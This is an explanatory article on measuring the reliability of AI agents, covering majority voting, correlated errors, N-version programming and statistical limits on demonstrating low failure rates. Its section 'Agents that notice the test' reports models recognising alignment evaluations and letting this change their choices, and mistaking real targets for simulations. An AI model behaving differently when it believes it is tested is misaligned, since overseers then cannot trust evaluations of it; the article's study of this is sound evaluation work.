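An agent can respond differently to the same request, so a retailer could run its refund agent three times on every request and follow the majority. Engineers have long protected hardware this way, using two-out-of-three voting. Three computers do the same calculation, and the system uses the result that at least two of them produce, so one faulty computer doesn't change the result.

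Suppose each computer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The system fails if exactly two computers are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³:

P(system fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, the system fails about three times in a trillion calculations. For the refund agent, which fails 5% of the time, a majority vote of three runs cuts the failure rate to 0.7%, and a vote of eleven runs would get about six decisions in a million wrong. The agent would go from 1.3 nines to more than five, at eleven times the cost.

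These figures are right only if the errors are independent. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in computers that have separate housings and power supplies and are shielded from their surroundings. Eleven runs of an agent use the same model and read the same email, so whatever misleads one may mislead the others.

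### A million moves without an error

The most striking success for voting is MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The goal is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models had failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) by Cognizant, the company whose laboratory led the work.

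MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves. Each call to the language model contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next call, so no call has to include a long history of earlier moves.

For each move, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. Splitting the task into single moves makes this practical because only identical answers add to the same tally. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each right 99% of the time, fewer than one answer in 20,000 would be entirely correct, and two identical answers would hardly ever occur.

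Before counting replies, MAKER also discards any that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten of those longer than 700 tokens.

The chance that the right answer wins a vote follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has j + k votes, and any particular order of those votes has probability pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Exchanging right and wrong votes gives an order in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. Whatever j is, the first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, and

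P(step is right) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, the formula gives these results for 1,048,575 steps:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one takes about one extra vote per step and adds two nines of reliability, which makes voting look attractive for long tasks.

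Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, with a required lead of three votes. In a trial it got 0.22% of moves wrong. At that rate, the formula gives a 99% chance of a perfect run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* lists a projected cost of $3,500. The even smaller GPT-4.1 nano costs less per token, but it got 36% of moves wrong, so it would have needed a lead of 29 votes, at a projected cost of $41,900.

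The full run contained no errors, but one move took 18 rounds of voting before the correct choice won. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this move the model repeatedly mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. It then proposed moving disk 13 onto disk 2, which breaks the rules.

Such repeated mistakes were more common than they would be if errors were independent. In the trial, Meyerson and colleagues had run the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it got none wrong both times. But the expected number of such moves was only 0.05 even if errors were independent, so the trial was too small to reveal a moderate correlation between errors. In the full run, the first two votes would be expected to both be wrong on at most one or two moves if errors were independent. This happened on many more moves, although discarding badly formatted replies reduced the number.

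The result also depended heavily on the strategy given in the prompt, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could do this too. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan for a million steps, and it can. A refund agent or a programming agent usually has to work out the plan as well.

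### When the wrong answer is the popular one

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a larger lead makes the mistake more likely to win. The right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and only 2% of the time when it must lead by ten.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to change places by sliding and jumping. The researchers again supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. These are the success rates of OpenAI's o4-mini over 50 attempts:

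| Checkers on each side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The voting method that completed a million moves in one puzzle failed within 200 moves in the other. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It typically miscounted when copying a long row of same-coloured checkers and left one out.

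When the first votes disagree, LEAD, the researchers' own method, has the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD then combines the predictions for the next move. A move that is hard to get right from one position is often easier from the position before it. With 13 checkers on each side, LEAD used almost five times as many tokens as voting.

LEAD can still miss a mistake when all the first votes agree on it. With 17 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 gave 17 identical wrong answers so often that almost no attempt would have succeeded. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had to raise the number of first votes to 70.

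The same problem affects the refund agent if, as in the earlier example, all its mistakes fall on the one request in ten that it has a 50% chance of getting wrong. A majority vote among any odd number of runs also has a 50% chance of being wrong on those requests, so voting leaves the overall failure rate at 5%, not the 0.7% given by the formula for three independent voters.

### Separate programs with the same faults

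Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves differed from model to model, so a vote among different models might do better. Software engineers tried a similar idea decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system follows the majority of the programs' outputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all of them on the same million inputs.

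Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more would have failed together on only about 127 tests if the programs had failed independently.

Some programmers made the same reasoning mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. They forgot the second case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear on this point.

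Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 results, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million more. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the model, the coding system or the programming language did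 not eliminate the shared failures.

Most of these failures had the same cause. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs:

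| Result over a million tests | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting removed the rare, very bad results and cut average failures by two-thirds, or about half a nine of reliability. If the three programs had failed independently at the average rate, a group would have failed less than once in a million tests. Instead, many groups contained at least two programs with the same fault and failed 419 times.

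This is closer to an agent's real work than a puzzle is, because each agent had to read a long specification and produce a working program, but it covers only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 shorter programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. Votes among programs from different models achieved a little over 40% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with less than 30% for votes among programs from a single model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

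### How often models share a mistake

Multiple-choice tests make shared mistakes easier to count. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting could not identify which one. A reliable way to check the answers would therefore have helped far more than adding voters.

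Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. If this is still true of the much stronger models released since, their remaining mistakes may be the hardest to remove by voting.

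Confidence does not reveal these mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examines 46 difficult science questions and finds six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. The four models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to establish how common this is.

A figure such as 87% can make voting look worse than it is, because it leaves out questions that only one model gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, including 20 that both miss, and give the same wrong answer to 18 of those 20. They agree on 90% of their joint mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which is 180 here, so the figure is 10%. The 10% figure is a better guide to whether one model can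 correct another.

### One misleading request in 1,000

Mistakes that all the models share limit how far voting can reduce failures, even if those mistakes are rare. Suppose that in one refund request out of 1,000, the courier marked the parcel "delivered" when it reached the local depot. Every model takes the status at face value and refuses a refund to a customer who has received nothing. Errors on all other requests are independent, and the refund agent's overall failure rate before voting is still 5%. Voting then can't bring the failure rate below one in 1,000.

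| Runs that vote | Wrong decisions per million if all errors are independent | Wrong decisions per million if one request in 1,000 misleads every run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 7,250 | 7,970 |
| 5 | 1,160 | 2,090 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,005 |

With three runs, the two cases are hard to tell apart. With eleven, the shared mistake causes almost all of the failures, and more runs cannot bring the total below 1,000 per million, or three nines. Different models would not help either. The request lacks the information they need, so the retailer has to correct the courier's data.

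The first two rows also show why a small trial can mislead. An engineer who tested up to three runs might conclude that the independence formula works and use it to predict the result for eleven runs, but the prediction would be too low by a factor of more than 150.

Butler and Finelli make this argument for software that controls aircraft and other life-critical systems. In one of their examples, three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. The probability that a two-out-of-three vote fails in a given hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be anything from zero to about one in 100 if they don't.

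To rule out the bad case, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which they can't do when joint failures are very rare. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures would then be about 1,000 times as frequent as if the programs failed independently, yet a 100-year test would most likely show none. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence in fairly unreliable programs but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones.

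Some engineers use disagreement as an alarm instead of trusting the majority. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. The retailer could likewise pay or refuse only when all three runs agree, and send the other requests to staff. If errors are independent, staff receive 14% of requests, and about 125 decisions per million are wrong. But all three runs make the same mistake about the courier's parcels, so this check doesn't catch it, and the number of wrong decisions rises to about 1,120 per million.

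### Which tasks suit voting

MAKER's method needs steps that someone can define in advance, each with a single right answer that the model is more likely to give than any wrong one. Some office work is like this, but much of it is not:

| Task | Can runs vote on each step? |
|---|---|
| Copying amounts from invoices into a ledger | Yes, because each field has one correct value |
| Converting files to a new format | Yes, and a program can often check each file as well |
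| Repairing a fault in software | Partly, because correct repairs can look different, though tests can compare what they do |
| Deciding a refund | Partly, because runs can vote on the recipient and the amount, but the policy may be unclear |
| Summarising a competitor's strategy | No, because good summaries differ and nobody knows the steps beforehand |

Agents may be able to do some of the splitting themselves. In a small experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide multiplication problems into simpler ones and vote on both the division and the answers. With enough votes, the agents solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication has well-defined parts and answers that are easy to compare, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended work.

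The vote must also come before the action. If five runs each issued a refund before comparing results, the customer would be paid five times. The runs should therefore only read records and propose a payment, and a separate program should count the votes and pay once. This is difficult when an agent has to act to learn something, for example by writing to a customer and waiting for a reply.

A retailer could test whether voting works for its own requests. Staff would first determine the right decision for each of 30,000 past requests, which would cost $60,000 at $2 a check. The retailer would then run agents based on several models many times on each request, without letting them make payments, and record how often each decision came up.

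The retailer should count the requests on which the most common decision is wrong, because additional votes can't correct those. If there were 30, voting could not get the failure rate much below one in 1,000, and staff could look for what they had in common. Counting them for each model separately and for the models together would show whether mixing models removes any. The retailer should also compare voting with one run of the best model and with a stronger model that costs as much as all the votes.

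## Whether a very low failure rate can be demonstrated

Suppose the retailer has several models vote on each request, tests this agent on 3,000 requests and finds no wrong decisions. This does not show that the agent meets five nines, because an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 requests would also make no wrong decisions in such a test about three times out of four.

### The rule of three

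If an agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put an upper limit on p, statisticians find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 clean runs the retailer can claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the multiple rises from 3 to 4.6, so the retailer needs about 4,600 clean runs. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the same multiples for the integrity levels of IEC 61508.

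| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 (five nines) | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Agent benchmarks are far too small to demonstrate five nines. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of GAIA's 165 tasks five times, or 825 runs in all. If an agent succeeded on every run, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3/825, or 0.36%, which is 2.4 nines. Even that overstates the evidence, because five runs of the same task are not independent. If every task always came out the same way, the test would contain only 165 independent results, and the limit would be 3/165, or 1.8%, which is 1.7 nines.

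An agent that fails during the test can still qualify, but the test has to be longer. The upper limit is about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. If the refund agent leaked one customer's data in its first 300,000 requests, it would need about 170,000 more without a leak to demonstrate five nines.

The agent also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 100,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure. To have an 80% chance, an agent would have to fail no more than once in 1.3 million runs.

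### 114,000 years of testing

Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. With ten copies running at once, testers would wait about a billion hours, or 114,000 years, for the first failure. Ten thousand copies would cut the wait to 114 years. A good estimate of the failure rate would take longer, because it needs more than one failure.

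They make an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure on one machine depends on how often the system acts in service:

| How often the system acts | Average test time before a failure |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
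| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A system that acts once a month will probably not act at all in any ten-hour period, so it can have a higher failure rate per action and still meet the target. Butler and Finelli consider these test times optimistic. Slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also have to check every answer.

The refund agent partly qualifies for the exception. It acts only when a request arrives, and the retailer can run as many copies as it can pay for. If a run takes two minutes and costs ten cents, 1,000 copies can complete 300,000 runs in ten hours for $30,000. But having staff check the decisions at $2 each would cost another $600,000. The retailer would also need 300,000 realistic requests, which would take 300 days to collect at 1,000 a day. A language model could generate requests much faster, but the failure rate measured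 on them might not apply to requests from real customers.

The aviation targets are still too strict to demonstrate by testing. If an agent completes ten tasks an hour, a limit of one dangerous failure per billion hours allows one in ten billion tasks. Demonstrating this would take 30 billion runs without a dangerous failure. At two minutes and ten cents per run, 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel would need more than 11 years and $3 billion, excluding the time and cost of checking their answers.

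### Learning from failures

Testers usually fix each fault as it appears and use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the program's reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this approach brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

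Butler and Finelli extrapolated this kind of improvement for six experimental programs. Testers of one program would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see no way to regain high confidence after a repair except through another long period in which the repair causes no failure. This is a serious problem for language models, because retraining a model to stop it misreading gift-card refunds may also change its answers to other requests.

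Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the next m runs will be clean after n clean runs is about

n / (n + m)

After a month of 30,000 requests without a leak, this observer would give even odds that the next 30,000 will also be leak-free. Better statistical methods can't improve much on this, because the evidence is scarce. Anyone who wants to be more confident needs evidence from outside the test.

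### Combining tests with prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods combine this prior knowledge with the test results, but the conclusion can depend heavily on how the engineers express their beliefs. Conservative Bayesian methods require only a partial statement of belief and give the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it and the test results.

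Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails exactly that often if the expert is right, and every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

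0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105

which is 21 times worse than the expert's claim. Fifty clean demands bring the figure down to 0.00057, because a system that always fails would have failed at once. But no amount of further success brings it below 0.0005, since the expert never said that the system might be better than that.

The same approach can shorten the retailer's test. Suppose engineers designed the refund system to leak data no more than once in a million requests, and are 90% confident that they succeeded. They want to claim that it meets the five-nines limit. In the worst case, the remaining 10% all falls just above that limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean runs, the odds that the system meets the limit are

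(0.9 / 0.1) × ((1 − 10⁻⁶) / (1 − 10⁻⁵))ⁿ

Reaching a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 83,000 runs without a failure instead of 300,000. Engineers who started 10% confident would need about 571,000.

Prior confidence therefore needs its own evidence. For driverless cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests getting this evidence from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The refund agent's payment guard could provide similar evidence about payments to the wrong person. Engineers have no comparable basis for being 90% confident that a language model on its own achieves six nines.

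### A chance of perfection

Runs without failure can support much stronger claims if an expert thinks the program may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues show that the conservative estimate of its failure rate then keeps falling towards zero as these runs accumulate, even if the expert initially saw only a small chance that the program had no faults.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) treats this "probability of perfection" as a separate claim from a low failure rate. Careful development and mathematical proof are evidence that a program has no faults, but not direct evidence that a faulty program fails only once in a billion hours. An engineer might reasonably believe that a few dozen lines of payment rules are completely correct, but could not reasonably believe this of a language model that already makes mistakes.

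Testers can sometimes try every possible input to a small program. A program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, estimates that 32 processor cores could try them all within a day. A guard that compares a few settings might be small enough to test this way, but an agent could receive a practically endless range of emails.

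The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain shows how a simple backup can reduce what testers have to demonstrate. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor, so the regulators accepted one in 1,000 for the software. Tests later supported that figure with high confidence. About 4,600 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence in a rate of one in 1,000.

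Readers often took Littlewood and Strigini's first paper to mean that the lowest failure rate anyone could demonstrate was fixed at one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading and wrote that the lowest demonstrable rate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the system's owners can afford.

### Proven in use

A vendor may offer a record of past service instead of a new test. Safety engineers call this a "proven in use" argument, and Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a typical case. A company wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 safety function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. The rule of three would require only 30 million hours. Yet they conclude that this approach generally doesn't work, because the conditions for the calculation rarely hold:

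- The mix of inputs in the new use has to be identical to the mix in the old one.
- Somebody must have detected every failure.
- The probability of failure must stay constant.
- Nothing left over from earlier runs may affect a new one.
- The program must be deterministic.

The word "identical" matters because some programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. If the old logs don't contain that combination but the new user's equipment sometimes sends it, the program will fail repeatedly despite its clean record. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe software whose developer was sure that it did not depend on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

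An agent that samples at random violates the last condition, but the rule of three doesn't require it. For a refund agent, the other conditions are harder to meet. If it keeps notes about earlier customers, one run can affect the next, so the retailer would have to clear the notes or test the agent with them. A clean record at a clothing shop is also weak evidence of how the agent will perform at a shop that sells gas heaters.

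Requests can change even within one shop. Suppose the retailer starts selling subscriptions after the test, one request in 1,000 is about a subscription, and the agent always gets these wrong. Its failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, even if it completed a million runs without a failure before the change. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests over time.

### New versions of the model

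*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, so each new version of a driverless car needs some road testing. By this standard, the retailer must restart its count after every model update. It needs 300 days to collect 300,000 real requests, but Anthropic gave users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only two months' notice before retiring it.

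The old version's record still has some value if there is good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough, given strong prior confidence, to claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. They calculate that the new version needs no further miles if engineers are certain it is no worse, about 19 million if they are 99% confident, and 170 million if they are 80% confident. The last figure is more than the old version needed with no earlier record.

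The last figure is higher because the engineers' confidence in the old version came from its design and does not automatically carry over to the new one. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison between versions. Developers of language models can run both versions on the same requests, but a test of a few thousand requests could easily miss a new fault that appears once in 50,000.

### When the checker is wrong

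Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that other doubts now matter more because faster computers have made it easier to run many tests. One doubt is whether the test oracle, the person or program that decides if an answer is right, is trustworthy. The oracle can also be slow. In Ashmore's tests of a control algorithm, each processor core could run about a million cases a second without checking the answers, but only 320 a second when it also checked them.

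Agent benchmarks contain far too many checking errors to support a five-nines claim. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks and found that they made agents look less accurate and more overconfident. An agent that solved a task correctly and said it was confident lost marks when the answer key was wrong.

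Staff can correct such errors by looking again at every run that the checker marks as a failure. Failures that the checker misses are more dangerous, because nobody looks at those runs again. If the checker catches only a share s of failures, the upper limit after n apparently clean runs is

3 / (s × n)

If the checker catches nine failures out of ten, the retailer needs about 333,000 clean runs instead of 300,000, which is manageable. But the checker can miss nearly all mistakes of a particular kind. A language model that checks refund decisions may accept the courier's wrong "delivered" status just as the agent did, and more runs will not reveal that mistake.

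Some failures are much easier to check for than others. A program can search every reply for names, addresses and order numbers that belong to other customers. This costs very little per reply, though it may miss a disclosure in unusual wording. The retailer could therefore gather evidence about leaks far more cheaply than evidence that every refund decision was right.

Logs should also record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the logs record only that it failed, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The refund agent's logs should likewise distinguish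 a wrongful refusal from a payment to a stranger.

Salako and Muhammad point out that if the monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, nobody can directly observe whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and their reconstruction may be wrong. A retailer faces a similar problem when the agent refuses a refund and the customer gives up.

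### Agents that notice the test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in service. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model often reasoned that real people it was targeting were part of a simulation.

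A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. As cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

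In the worst case, the runs that an agent recognises as tests provide no evidence of how it behaves in service. If it recognises 96% of its tests, only 12,000 of 300,000 clean runs count as evidence. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000, or 3.6 nines.

This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes. AISI's figure comes from alignment evaluations, which often put a model in suspicious circumstances. An agent that misreads a refund policy also has no obvious reason to read it better in a test. The worst case is more relevant to deliberate violations, such as using a forbidden tool. The retailer can reduce the problem by giving the agent real requests through the normal channel, so that it sees few signs of a test, and having staff decide what each customer receives.

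### Looking for rare failures directly

Testers can sample dangerous situations more often than they would occur at random, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference. This technique, called importance sampling, saves them from waiting for rare failures to turn up by chance. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers already use it to test driverless cars in simulated traffic.

Suppose one email in 10,000 mentions another customer's order, and the refund agent leaks data in one of every 100 such cases. Its overall leak rate from this cause is

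1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

With random requests, the retailer would need about a million runs to see one leak. If it collects or writes 10,000 emails of this kind, it will see about 100 leaks and can estimate the leak rate for such emails well. To estimate the rate across all requests, it must also know how common these emails are. If they are ten times as common as it thinks, its estimate will be a tenth of the true rate.

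Importance sampling measures a danger that somebody has already identified, but it doesn't show that all other requests are safe. If the retailer also completes 3,000 runs on ordinary requests without a leak, the rule of three still allows a leak rate of up to one in 1,000 on those requests, which is 1,000 times the rate the retailer has just measured.

Another shortcut is to use the model's own token probabilities. Testers who can see them can find, for example, that the model has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing "approve" for a fraudulent request, without running the model a million times. This works best when one token determines the outcome. A model might leak information through thousands of different sentences, and testers would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Companies that rent a model often cannot see the probabilities.

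Testers can repeat this for many requests, see how quickly the highest risks grow as the sample gets larger, and extend the trend to the millions of requests expected in service. The forecast may help them decide where to look next. But it assumes that the trend continues beyond the data, and Butler and Finelli warn that a model can fit moderately reliable systems well and still be wrong about extremely reliable ones. A single unusual request missing from the sample could account for most of the real risk.

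### What driverless cars have demonstrated

Driving gives the best idea of what a very large record can establish. In 2016, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

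without a death, to show with 95% confidence that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles, because some deaths would occur along the way. With conservative Bayesian methods, Zhao and colleagues get 69 million death-free miles if engineers are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than people, and 476 million if they are 10% confident.

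Waymo's cars have since driven about as many miles as RAND's first figure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence because the miles were driven on public roads rather than in a simulation, and because injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so 270 million miles is enough for a meaningful comparison.

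The record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Even with no deaths, the record would barely reach RAND's threshold, and one death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The cars also ran different software versions during those years, so a strict assessor could not count all the miles as evidence for the latest version.

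The record also falls far short of the targets for aircraft. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for about 13.5 million hours. For a kind of failure that never happened in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 200 times the limit for a catastrophic condition in an aircraft.

A low average failure rate can also hide a weakness in particular situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune. The company says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so a count of injury crashes would include none of these incidents. By the end of the month, Waymo had also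 issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Waymo could demonstrate an improvement over human drivers because people crash often enough to give a measurable crash rate. The retailer can compare its agent with its staff in the same way, using much less data. If staff get 2% of refund decisions wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, checking about 2,300 decisions from each would give the retailer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The retailer would still need 300,000 requests without a leak to show that the agent leaks data less than once in 100,000 requests.
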